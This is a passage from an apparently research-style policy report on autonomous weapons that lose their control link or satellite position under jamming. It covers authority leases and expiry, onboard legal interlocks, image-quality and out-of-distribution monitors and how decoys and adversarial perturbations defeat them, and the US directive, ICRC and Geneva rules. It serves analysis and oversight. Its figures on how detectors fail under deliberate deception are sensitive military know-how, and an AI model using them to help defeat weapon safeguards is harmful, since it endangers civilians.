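People often enter a target area in those last moments. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024) cites a New York Times analysis of US military records on civilian casualties. In more than half of the cases that the military accepted as credible, someone had entered the camera's view between firing and impact. These cases accounted for 10 per cent of the civilian casualties the military acknowledged. The military is also most likely to identify this kind of case by itself, so these cases probably make up a smaller share of all harmful strikes than of accepted cases.

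A longer blind interval leaves more time for conditions to change. If relevant changes happen at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one in a blind interval *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). At an illustrative rate of one change per hour, the chance is about 0.1 per cent in 4 seconds of terminal guidance, 1 per cent in 36 seconds, 39 per cent in half an hour and 86 per cent in two hours. The true rate varies greatly by location. Conditions on a busy road may change every few seconds, while those in an empty field may not change all day.

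During a 4-second approach, the most likely change is that a person or vehicle comes into view, which the weapon's camera might detect. During a two-hour flight, a ceasefire may begin, friendly troops may advance, or the commander may call off the attack, and the camera may show no sign of any of these.

A 30-second lease would rarely affect the 4-second approach, but on a long flight the first long interruption would end the weapon's authority. One compromise is to let the weapon loiter without renewing its lease but require a renewal before it starts an attack. The blind interval would then cover only the final approach, although jamming could still prevent the attack by blocking that renewal.

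People can also make more of the decisions before launch. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" for operations that are too fast or too slow for a person to follow in real time, modelled on the medical directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they later can't decide. Commanders would work through simulations and decide in advance what the weapon may do. This gives them time for careful judgement, but the directive can't include information that arrives after launch.

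### Limits that travel with the weapon

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a technical and legal system for enforcing such advance decisions, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A registry ties each AI system to a person or organisation that is legally responsible for it. Planners write the AI system's limits as software rules alongside ordinary legal text, and a component called the "legal interlock" tests each proposed action against the rules. The interlock can allow the action, refuse it or refer it to a person, among other responses.

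A weapon would carry limits drawn from the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan, and a chip inside it would enforce them without a link. The plan would set an area, a period and permitted classes of target, and the weapon's authority would lapse outside those limits. A revocation would trigger a hardware stop, but only once the weapon received it. In the paper's fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone loses contact in the mountains and continues under the rules it carries. If its commander revokes the mission, the drone stops when the link returns.

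AULA therefore combines expiry with revocation, but its expiry may come too late. In the worked example, suppose the mission plan expires five minutes after impact. The cancellation doesn't arrive, the attack is within the limits the chip checks, and the weapon strikes, just as it would if its authority lasted until revoked.

Two clauses in the architecture could change this. Under a "call-home clause", an AI agent loses its authority a set time after losing contact with the person responsible for it. With a limit of 30 seconds, this would work as a lease. But the paper's plan for weapons without a link relies on area, period and target class, and doesn't specify a call-home time. The other clause can require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer before certain attacks. If the weapon had to collect these in flight, jamming would prevent the attack.

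AULA also records when authority legally ended and when the system actually stopped, so investigators can measure the gap. In the worked example, the commander's side would have a record of the cancellation, but the weapon's record would still be on board. Blycha and colleagues' drone delivers its records when it reconnects, which a single-use weapon that explodes on its target cannot do.

Blycha and colleagues write that, without a link, the chip works from its "last snapshot" of the rules. They acknowledge that they have not yet formally specified how it should behave in that state or which attacks it must withstand. They also acknowledge that the chip does not restrict anything the rules omit, and that commanders and legal officers must still judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The group plans a separate paper on weapons and has not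 yet published results from its simulations of harm from AI agents.

The limits stored on the weapon also depend on its sensors. A spoofed position can defeat the area limit, and if the recognition software misidentifies a tractor as a tank, the chip will treat the target as permitted.

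## Can a weapon tell that its camera and recognition software still work as tested?

Recognition software can mistake a tractor for a tank for several reasons. Mud on the lens may blur the picture. Snow may cover the tractor, and the software may have learned only from summer pictures. An opponent may have put a mock turret on the tractor to draw fire. The software may report "tank" with high confidence in each case, so its answer alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

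A broken or blocked camera is usually the easiest problem to detect. Engineers know most of the ways a camera fails and can test for them, and a black or frozen picture is wrong whatever the camera is pointed at. Unfamiliar conditions are harder to detect because the picture is accurate, and the monitor has to determine whether the software can interpret it. Instruments can measure some conditions, such as altitude and brightness, but they can't measure whether the software has learned to recognize a tractor. Deception is the hardest to detect because the opponent chooses what to show the camera and will try to make it look normal.

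### Checks on the camera and the flight conditions

The simplest monitor checks that new pictures keep arriving, as the safety cage of Gomez and colleagues does. A camera with mud on its lens would pass this check, so a monitor also needs to measure picture quality.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested such measurements on the drone that looked for people at an air-taxi landing site. After interviewing experts, Torens and colleagues chose four image properties: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the shades are, used in place of contrast) and the share of the picture made up of edges. On the last flight, they blurred the images by putting three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with its camera pointing straight down, all within the limits, so the checks on altitude, speed and camera angle found no problem.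 Brightness, saturation and entropy were also much the same as on other flights, but the edge value was at most 0.01 in the blurred images, compared with at least 0.1 in the rest.

A tenfold gap is easily wide enough to set an alarm threshold within it, but the team found the gap by analysing the recordings, and for only one kind of blur. Smooth snow might also produce few edges and set off a false alarm, and a half-covered lens might still show enough edges to pass the check.

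The team also measured how much the limits on altitude, speed and camera angle helped the recognition software. The team used mannequins in place of people and labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 mannequins. Across all flights, the software found 51 per cent of the mannequins, and 74 per cent of its detections were correct. In images taken within the limits, these figures rose to 87 and 96 per cent.

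The limits helped to separate pictures the software could interpret from those it could not. But some flights went far outside the limits, so the comparison shows little about a drone just outside them. Even within the limits, the software missed about one mannequin in eight. The tests took place in daylight on an open airfield, whereas people in a war zone may be under trees, in trenches or inside vehicles.

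An air taxi can also hover and take more images. Its pilot sees the picture, a warning light and a count of the images flagged in the last 30 seconds, and can abort the landing. A weapon on its final approach has only seconds to take images, and if its link has failed, no pilot can check them. The flights did not test an automatic response because DLR had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot.

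### Choosing an input that is still valid

When one sensor is outside its valid conditions, another may still be usable. *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain* (Torens, Schirmer and Durak) describes software that chooses which inputs an aircraft uses. Each sensor or recognition program has its own operational design domain, the conditions in which it is valid. At each step, the software computes every state the aircraft could reach next and turns on the smallest set of inputs that includes at least one valid input for each of those states.

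In one example, a lidar altimeter is valid up to 30 metres and a satellite-based one from 15 to 1,000 metres. An aircraft at 30 metres might be at 25, 30 or 35 metres one step later. The lidar would be invalid at 35 metres, so the software selects the satellite altimeter, which covers all three heights. The software can choose between recognition programs in the same way, with one trained on pictures taken below 20 metres and another on pictures taken from 20 to 50 metres.

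This approach suits small drones, which often lack the power and computing capacity to run every program at once. It also lets engineers add a program for new conditions without retraining the old ones. The researchers designed the selection to include a valid input whenever one exists. However, they assumed that components switch on instantly, and DLR had not yet tested the method in flight.

If jamming cuts off the example aircraft's satellite signal at 200 metres, the aircraft has no valid altimeter, because its lidar works only below 30 metres. The paper leaves such cases to emergency procedures. The selection software also needs the aircraft's height to determine which altimeter is valid, so a false height could make it select the wrong one.

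### Scoring how unfamiliar a picture is

Out-of-distribution detection scores how unlike the training data an input is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It is meant to catch departures that no instrument measures, such as an unknown type of vehicle. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance. With the sign reversed so that a larger value means a stranger picture, the version described by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, is

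*d*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*e*(*x*) − μ*c*) Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ*c*)ᵀ.

*e*(*x*) is the list of numbers, called features, that the recognition software computes from picture *x* before it names the object. For each class *c*, such as "tank", μ*c* is the average of those features over the training pictures. Σ measures how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance from the picture's features to the nearest class average, in units of normal variation.

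DLR's image monitor applies the same kind of distance to its four image properties. Suppose that brightness and the number of edges have a correlation of 0.9 in the training pictures. A new picture that is two standard deviations above average in both scores about 4, while one that is two above in brightness and two below in edges scores 80. Separate checks on each property would treat the two pictures alike, but the distance is much larger for the second because bright pictures with few edges are very unusual in the training set.

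Li and colleagues argue that unusual features are a poor sign that an object falls outside the classes the software was trained on. Software trained to tell one class from another learns only the features that help with that task. They trained a recognition program on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how unusual a picture's features are, ranked a random dog picture as more unusual than a random picture from the trained classes with probability 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5. The program's training had not required it to learn what separates a dog from a cat. Similarly, software trained to tell tanks from trucks may never have learned what separates a tank from a tractor.

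Other detectors treat low confidence in the software's answer as a warning. This confuses difficulty telling familiar objects apart with encountering an unfamiliar one. The software may have low confidence about whether a distant vehicle is a tank or a truck, even though it was trained extensively on both, and high confidence that an unfamiliar tractor is a tank.

### What no detector can guarantee

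Training data contain valid pictures but not everything else a camera might see. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a detector can learn to recognize foreign data from valid examples alone. They call the task learnable if, as the training data grow, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest its family of models can achieve. The algorithm must do this at a guaranteed rate for every combination of valid and foreign data under consideration.

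If every combination is allowed, the task is not learnable for any family of models that can divide inputs into valid and foreign in at least two ways. One reason is that the same picture can occur in both groups. But Fang and colleagues proved that the task can also be unlearnable when the groups never overlap. Their proof assumes that every input has at least one model in the family that rejects it, that the family has limited complexity (a finite "VC dimension", as neural networks normally have), and that there is no limit on how many different inputs its models can accept.

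They also proved that when valid and foreign data don't overlap, models built on fully connected neural networks can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition, because it has a fixed number of pixels and each can take only so many values. But this is little practical help, because a detector could satisfy the definition by accepting only pictures identical to ones it had already seen, and it would need more training pictures than anyone could collect. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of the paper, proves similar limits on how well a detector ranks valid inputs above foreign ones, so adjusting the alarm threshold does not remove the problem.

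In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of training data needed could differ from case to case. They disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that OOD detection can still be unlearnable under this definition when valid and foreign data don't overlap. It becomes learnable if a fixed minimum distance separates the two.

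These theorems rule out a guarantee for all cases, but a particular detector may still work well in a particular place. The minimum distance helps explain why deception is so hard to detect. A snowy field may look very different from the summer pictures a detector was trained on, but the maker of a decoy tries to remove any difference the detector could use.

### How detectors perform on unfamiliar pictures

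How well detectors work depends heavily on what the foreign pictures show. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors, each set to accept 95 per cent of valid pictures. Paired with a leading recognition model, the best detector for each of 11 established test sets missed between 1.2 and 48.2 per cent of the foreign pictures.

They then built a harder set of 655 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. People had filed each picture under one of the categories, but it showed something else. One showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. The same model missed 65 per cent of these pictures, and every combination of model and detector missed at least 51 per cent. These pictures had already fooled people, so most foreign pictures should be easier. But a weapon may meet many lookalikes, such as civilian versions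 of military trucks.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models that compare pictures with written labels, and found that listing the objects to look out for helped a great deal. With the best standard detector, the models missed an average of 77.8 per cent of the hard pictures. This fell to 58.6 per cent when they also had a list of lookalikes written by a language model, and to 13.8 per cent when they had the correct names of the foreign objects. A weapon's designers could list the civilian vehicles most similar to each target, though the list would leave out any they had not thought of.

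A detector that works well on everyday photographs may also fail on other kinds of image. With all five image models in *SABRE* (2026), detectors that led on everyday photographs did worse than chance on images of medical tissue, because they rated normal tissue as stranger than the foreign images. *TASTE* (2026) also found large differences between types of image corruption. A drone's thermal images also look very different from everyday photographs, so engineers would have to test a weapon's detector on images from its own sensors.

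An alarm also reveals little about its cause. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that scores for different kinds of foreign input overlapped heavily, even when each kind was easy to tell from valid data. A score might therefore show that something is wrong but not whether the cause is dirt, snow or a decoy.

### How they perform under deliberate deception

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested detectors against small changes calculated to make foreign pictures look valid. When each pixel could change by about 3 per cent of the brightness range, all seven existing detectors missed more than 99 per cent of the foreign pictures. The researchers' own method, which adds random noise to a picture many times and checks how stable the score is, missed 82 to 94 per cent under the same changes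 and 51 to 60 per cent when the changes were below 1 per cent.

These attacks assume an opponent who knows the detector's inner workings and can alter the digital picture directly. A real opponent usually has to alter the object or the scene without knowing how the software will respond, but a full-size decoy can change far more than 3 per cent of the brightness. The attacks are therefore a severe test of the detectors, but their results don't give a failure rate for decoys in the field.

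Training can make a detector harder to deceive. *HALO* (2025) uses a simple two-class example to show that training the recognition software to resist attacks is not enough, and that the detector needs training against attacks on both valid and foreign pictures. *RODEO* (2025) trained a detector in a related way, but the detector's average score still fell from 83.7 per cent on unaltered pictures to 63.5 per cent under attack.

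Testing pictures in batches can be more effective than testing them one at a time. *USAD* (2026) kept false alarms to 1 per cent of batches with a small natural change and detected over 99 per cent of attacked batches. A weapon could not easily collect a comparable batch in the last seconds of an attack, because successive pictures of one target are nearly identical.

### A thousand missions with the same monitor

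A monitor's usefulness depends on how often weapons leave their certified conditions, as well as on its error rates. Suppose a monitor makes one decision per mission. It accepts 95 per cent of valid missions and misses 17 per cent of departures, close to the best result on one of the easier sets in Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 missions. It also shows how many departures the monitor would miss if its miss rate were 65 per cent, as on their hardest set.

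| Missions outside certified conditions | Valid missions stopped | Departures undetected at a 17% miss rate | Departures undetected at a 65% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 3 | 13 |
| 200 | 40 | 34 | 130 |
| 500 | 25 | 85 | 325 |

When only 20 missions leave their certified conditions, the monitor with the 17 per cent miss rate raises about 66 alarms, 49 of them false, so crews would have good reason to ignore it or turn it off. When 500 missions leave their certified conditions, perhaps after the first heavy snow, nearly all the alarms are correct, but the monitor still lets about 560 missions continue, and 85 of these, or 15 per cent, are outside those conditions.

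A stricter threshold would catch more departures but also stop more valid missions. Planners can't choose the best balance without estimating how common departures are, and that rate may change overnight if the weather shifts or the opponent introduces a new decoy.

False alarms also multiply if the monitor checks every picture. DLR's software could process up to 15 pictures per second, or 60 in a 4-second approach. If each picture had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, only about 5 per cent of valid missions would finish without one. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the weapon reacts, which removes many random errors but doesn't help when the software misidentifies the same tractor as a tank in every picture.

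### One camera with three jobs

Torens and colleagues describe the use of several sensors as a strength of their landing-site monitor. The satellite receiver supports the geofence and altitude checks, while the camera supplies pictures to the recognition software and the image monitor. If jamming removes the satellite signal, a small drone may also have to navigate by matching camera pictures to a map. The same camera then supports the position estimate, target recognition and the image monitor.

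Suppose each of these three functions fails on 5 per cent of flights. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together on about one flight in 8,000. But if every failure is caused by smoke or snow that disables all three at once, they fail together on one flight in 20. A safety case that multiplied the three rates would then underestimate the risk of losing all three by a factor of 400.

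Thick smoke may be fairly safe, because it changes the picture so much that even a simple image check should detect it. Thin smoke or light snow could be more dangerous, because the picture might still pass the quality check when the software misses a person or map matching gives the wrong street.

The functions can also share weaknesses in software. A Mahalanobis detector that uses the recognition software's own features can't tell a tractor from a tank if those features don't distinguish them. DLR's recognition software and monitors also ran on the same onboard computer. The team didn't include independent hardware in its tests, although it recognised that such hardware matters for certification.

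### What a second kind of sensor adds

A thermal camera detects heat, so it works in the dark and often through thin smoke. It could expose a wooden decoy that looks real in visible light but has no warm engine. But a real tank that has stood for hours may also be cold, and an opponent can heat a decoy. Radar works in darkness and through smoke, fog and most falling snow, but a small radar gives a much coarser picture. Radar also transmits, so an opponent can detect and try to jam it.

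Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault that neither would show alone. If the ordinary camera detects a tank and the thermal camera detects nothing, at least one result is unreliable. As with two position sources, the weapon can't determine which without further evidence.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how independent the monitors' errors are. Suppose each sensor has its own monitor with a 17 per cent miss rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and an alarm from either stops the attack. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss about 3 per cent of departures but stop nearly 10 per cent of valid missions. If both monitors always missed the same departures, the miss rate would stay at 17 per cent.

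A second sensor also adds weight, uses power and needs its own recognition software, which engineers must train and test separately. A reusable aircraft spreads the cost over many flights, but a basic FPV drone flies only once, and a good thermal camera can cost as much as the drone. An army buying millions of these drones would probably reserve the second sensor for night missions that need it, and many of the other drones would have no independent check on their only camera.

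## What do law and policy require of a weapon that has lost its link or its position?

The law of war binds states, parties to a conflict and individual people, so a jammed weapon can't break it. Governments have agreed on this point, and it appears in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). When a weapon loses its link or its position, the legal duties therefore stay with the people who designed, approved and launched it, even though they may no longer be able to affect what it does.

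The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, but its policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

### Jamming as a normal circumstance

Article 36 of the protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC's position paper of October 2025, updated in March 2026, the reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances of use. Jamming brought down the drone on nearly a third of the sorties that Jajcay counted, so jamming is a normal circumstance of use in Ukraine. A review that assumed a working link would leave out conditions in which the weapon will often fly.

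A state must also repeat the Article 36 review if a modification changes how the weapon functions or what effects it has. A $50 to $100 guidance module changes what steers an FPV drone after the link fails, so adding one probably requires a new review. The ICRC doesn't count a weapon as autonomous just because it can lock on to a target that a person has chosen, but Article 36 applies to every new weapon, autonomous or not.

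The ICRC also holds that, for each use of an autonomous weapon, users must understand how its sensors work and how it reacts to spoofing and other countermeasures. If they can't sufficiently predict its effects in the circumstances, the ICRC regards the launch as tantamount to blind firing, which violates the ban on indiscriminate attacks. It compares this to guided munitions, whose users must know whether the guidance relies on GPS or a laser before they can judge an attack against an enemy who uses spoofing or smoke. By this standard, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into known spoofing without knowing how it handles a false position breaks the law at launch, even if the weapon hits the right target.

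### To whom must it become apparent?

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to call off or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The article does not name the person to whom this must become apparent. When there is a working video link, that person is usually the operator.

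Suppose jamming has cut the link to a weapon, and an observer near the target sees a bus full of civilians arrive. The observer tells the commander, who wants to call off the attack. The danger to the civilians is now apparent to the attacking side, but the commander can't get the cancellation to the weapon. The weapon's software may also have detected the bus, but software has no legal duties, and its detection doesn't make the danger apparent to a person unless someone receives it.

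The ICRC describes the duty as doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack, where "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander who tries to cancel but can't get through has probably not breached the duty at that moment. Awkwardly, this means the duty requires less as jamming isolates the weapon more completely.

The ICRC looks at the earlier choice of weapon. It argues that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse failing to take a precaution that would have been feasible with a different one. If the commander could have sent a drone on a fibre-optic cable, which would have let the operator cancel the attack, the rules may have required that choice. Because cable has drawbacks, that would depend on what the unit had and where the target was.

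The ICRC does not accept that instructions issued before an attack are sufficient by themselves, because the duty to cancel an attack continues after launch. It also considers technical features such as self-deactivation insufficient by themselves. This is a serious objection to relying only on advance instructions or on limits stored in a chip.

The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine contact mines, which the ICRC cites as a precedent, dealt with lost control much more concretely. It required an unanchored mine to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceased to control it, and an anchored mine to become harmless as soon as it broke loose from its mooring. The first rule resembles a lease, because the mine can stay armed for only a limited time after control ends, and the second responds to lost position. But the breaking of a mooring can disarm a mine mechanically,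 while a spoofed receiver gives a weapon no comparable sign that it has left its place.

### Stop, or obtain input

Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in 2023, comes closer to a rule for jammed weapons. It requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. A weapon must also complete an engagement within its time frame, area and other constraints. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or obtain operator input before continuing. If jamming blocks that input, the weapon must terminate the engagement.

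The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), mentioned only a time frame for engagements. The 2023 text added the geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints, which are much harder to check under jamming than the time. It also replaced "seek" operator input with "obtain". Under the old wording, someone might have argued that a weapon complied if it sent a request that jamming blocked and then carried on, but the new wording rules this out. The 2012 directive expected tests and training to "ensure" this behaviour, but the 2023 text asks only for sufficient confidence in it.

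The requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it would apply to an American drone with terminal guidance. Weapons with greater autonomy also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the general requirement to stop or obtain input.

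Some weapons are exempt from the senior review because an operator supervises them, for example when they defend a base against incoming missiles. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements, even if the weapon system fails. Its definition of failure includes loss of function caused by jamming or degraded communications. A weapon whose supervision depends entirely on one radio link that an enemy can jam therefore fits the definition poorly, and arguably needs the senior review.

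The directive also instructs senior US commanders to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification and approval. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring that a weapon stay within its certified conditions, and the duty falls on the commander. Before fielding, officials must verify that a "monitoring regime" exists to identify changes in the environment, the data and the weapon's use. People who review data between missions could meet that requirement, and the directive does not require a runtime monitor on the weapon itself.

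### The clause on lost communications

The 2012 directive had a specific rule for lost links. If communications degraded or failed, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms had to be unable to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, a jammed drone could continue to the truck its pilot had locked on to, but could not search for another truck to attack.

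The 2023 text drops this clause and exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from the senior review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to function as an autonomous weapon. If a manufacturer adds a mode that searches for new targets when the link fails, the weapon now counts as autonomous and needs senior approval, whereas in 2012 it would have failed the design condition for ordinary approval as semi-autonomous. The two rules may often lead to the same review in practice, but lawyers must now infer from a definition what used to be an explicit design requirement for lost communications.

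A lost position can also undermine the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Homing munitions that lock on only after launch count as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the operator's chosen targets will be within the seeker's view when it switches on. This depends on the munition being in the right place. If spoofing has moved it 2 kilometres off course, the seeker may switch on over vehicles that no operator has considered, even though the weapon's design and classification have not changed.

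The passage of time can also make it unclear what a weapon may attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. Under the Pentagon's directive, an operator can select a particular formation as a target group, but not a general type of tank, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search for the individual vehicles. An operator with a link to the swarm could look at the new situation and choose again, but without a link the decision is left to the software unless planners made it in advance.

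### What the testers must show

Operational testers have to gather evidence that a weapon meets these requirements, and DoD Manual 5000.101 requires that evidence to cover performance across the whole operational space. Because the directive requires weapons to work against realistic countermeasures, that space includes expected jamming, which flights with a clear satellite signal don't test.

The directive also covers changes made after the initial operational tests. If the Pentagon's director of testing requires it, each new or revised "operating state" must undergo its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require new tests of the whole system. A mode that the weapon enters when it loses its position seems to be such a state. A software update that changed when the weapon enters that mode, or what it does there, might therefore require new tests.

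Enemy countermeasures can also make an approval outdated. If a weapon needed the senior review, a modified version must be reviewed again when the expected countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. In Ukraine, each side soon finds a way around the other's jamming, so frequent updates could often require new reviews. The directive partly addresses this by requiring tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data, but fast updates are useful only if they can be tested as quickly.

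### A revision and a bill

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 may soon be replaced. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on 8 June 2026 that the president was directing the armed forces to adopt AI faster. According to Just Security, the order, a national security memorandum known as NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended around early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

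Congress may write some of the same requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The draft would require weapons to allow supervision, include methods for intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. It would also create a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The full Senate and the House of Representatives would still have to accept the draft.

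A fail-safe that hands control to a person cannot work once a weapon has lost its only link to that person. To protect against jamming, the bill would therefore need to require either an alternative link or automatic termination. It also makes the Pentagon's test office responsible for establishing that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, which makes rigorous tests under jamming less likely.

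### What the Geneva drafts would limit

The experts in Geneva worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. The experts' draft of 18 December 2025 prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons if the user can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also lists control measures that states "should" take. The table shows how the most relevant measures apply to jamming.

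| Measure in the December 2025 draft | If the control link fails | If satellite navigation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the duration | Still works, with an onboard clock | Still works, unless the clock depends on satellite time |
| Limit the number of engagements | Still works, with an onboard counter | Still works |
| Limit the operation to a defined perimeter | Works while the weapon has a reliable position | Works until the position error could reach the boundary |
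| Let a person deactivate the weapon in time | Fails | Works, though the operator may not know where the weapon is |
| Make the weapon destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | Still works | A timer works; a trigger at the boundary may not |

The draft joins the last two measures with "and/or", so either would be enough. A state could meet this provision with only a radio switch, which would fail exactly when jamming had isolated the weapon. The ICRC wants a stricter rule, which would require a weapon that doesn't allow its user to monitor and deactivate it in time to be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with self-deactivation as a backup. It isn't entirely clear whether this rule covers a weapon that has a radio switch but is being jammed, since the weapon's design allows intervention even though the jamming prevents it. The ICRC's stated purpose is to ensure that the user can cancel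 an attack when the law requires it, so the rule should probably cover this case.

The wording of the definition changed again in 2026, in a way that matters for weapons that behave differently under jamming. A draft of 5 June referred to "functionally integrated technological components". The final report, which the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September, describes a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new phrase covers looser networks, in which the sensors that contribute to an attack may vary with the circumstances. A weapon that uses a remote radar until jamming cuts its link, and only its own camera afterwards, is in effect two combinations, and lawyers would need to review both.

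According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the final session, the group's chair stressed that a weapon is classified by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that chooses its own targets only after losing its link would therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon even while a pilot was flying it. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on what the makers intend.

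The definition also excludes many weapons. The chair distinguished between a category of targets, within which the system chooses, and a specific group that the people carrying out the attack have chosen. Drones that only follow a target selected by a pilot appear to fall outside the definition, and that includes most of the terminal guidance described earlier. The Geneva limits on area and duration would not apply to those weapons, although Articles 36 and 57 still would.

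In its comments on the August draft, the ICRC (2026) supported the prohibition on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, which it saw as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the September report did not fully reflect the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

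### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose a new binding treaty because they consider existing law sufficient, Reuters reported in March 2026 (via ThePrint). Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, put a detailed version of this position on record in September, when it accepted the report on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that "must" only restates duties a state already has. In its view, references to human control do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, which implies that losing the link does not in itself breach any obligation.

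The position has some merit, since the ICRC derives most of its proposed limits from existing rules and thinks a rigorous legal review should already produce many of them. But it notes that states disagree about which limits follow from those rules. A general duty to take feasible precautions doesn't specify whether a weapon must carry a timer, so two governments can apply it in good faith and build weapons that behave in opposite ways when jammed.

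The dispute will continue for at least two more years. On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to hold further talks to develop rules within that time, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement does not settle whether the new rules will be binding.

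### Must a weapon in doubt stop?

None of these rules expressly covers a weapon that can't tell whether it is inside its limits. In the earlier example, a weapon's estimated position is 300 metres inside the boundary, with a possible error of 500 metres. The US directive requires the weapon to stop or obtain input if it is "unable" to complete the engagement within its area. A lawyer who read this permissively would say the weapon is unable only if it has actually left the area or can't avoid leaving. A lawyer who read it strictly would say a weapon can't keep to a limit it can't check, so it must stop.

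The permissive reading has some support in the text. The directive explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, and that it does not mean never engaging targets. If every lost position ended an attack, an opponent could defeat the weapon with a jammer alone. But the permissive reading would also, absurdly, give the weapons with the least information the most freedom to continue, and would never require a drone with no position data to stop.

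The strict reading can severely limit a weapon's use. With the instruments from the earlier example, a weapon that lost its satellite signal 500 metres inside the boundary would have to stop after about 166 seconds, even if it was still well inside. Under the permissive reading, it could fly on for five minutes, by which time its position estimate might be wrong by 2.6 kilometres.

The directive's wording suggests a middle course between these options. It requires testing, training and procedures to provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will stay within its constraints, and planners can sometimes establish that confidence before launch. For example, if the weapon cannot reach the boundary of its permitted area within its time limit, it can continue without checking its position. If neither the planners nor the weapon can show that it will stay inside, there is no basis for that confidence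 and the weapon should stop. The directive does not state this explicitly, but a revision could.

In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions presumes that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used by civilians is not a military objective. It does not presume that a weapon is outside its permitted area when its position is uncertain. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, but the loss of a link or a position does not by itself make that apparent.

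Attackers must still do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. A pilot who identified a tank 4 seconds before impact has met this duty, but nobody has looked at a target that a weapon finds for itself half an hour after losing its link. For such weapons, the ICRC requires users to ensure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area in which the weapon is active. If the weapon can lose its position and keep searching, that area is everywhere it could reach, rather than the area marked on the mission plan. At 150 kilometres per hour, the weapon could reach anywhere within nearly 2,000 square kilometres after ten minutes.

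## What should a weapon do when it can no longer check its conditions?

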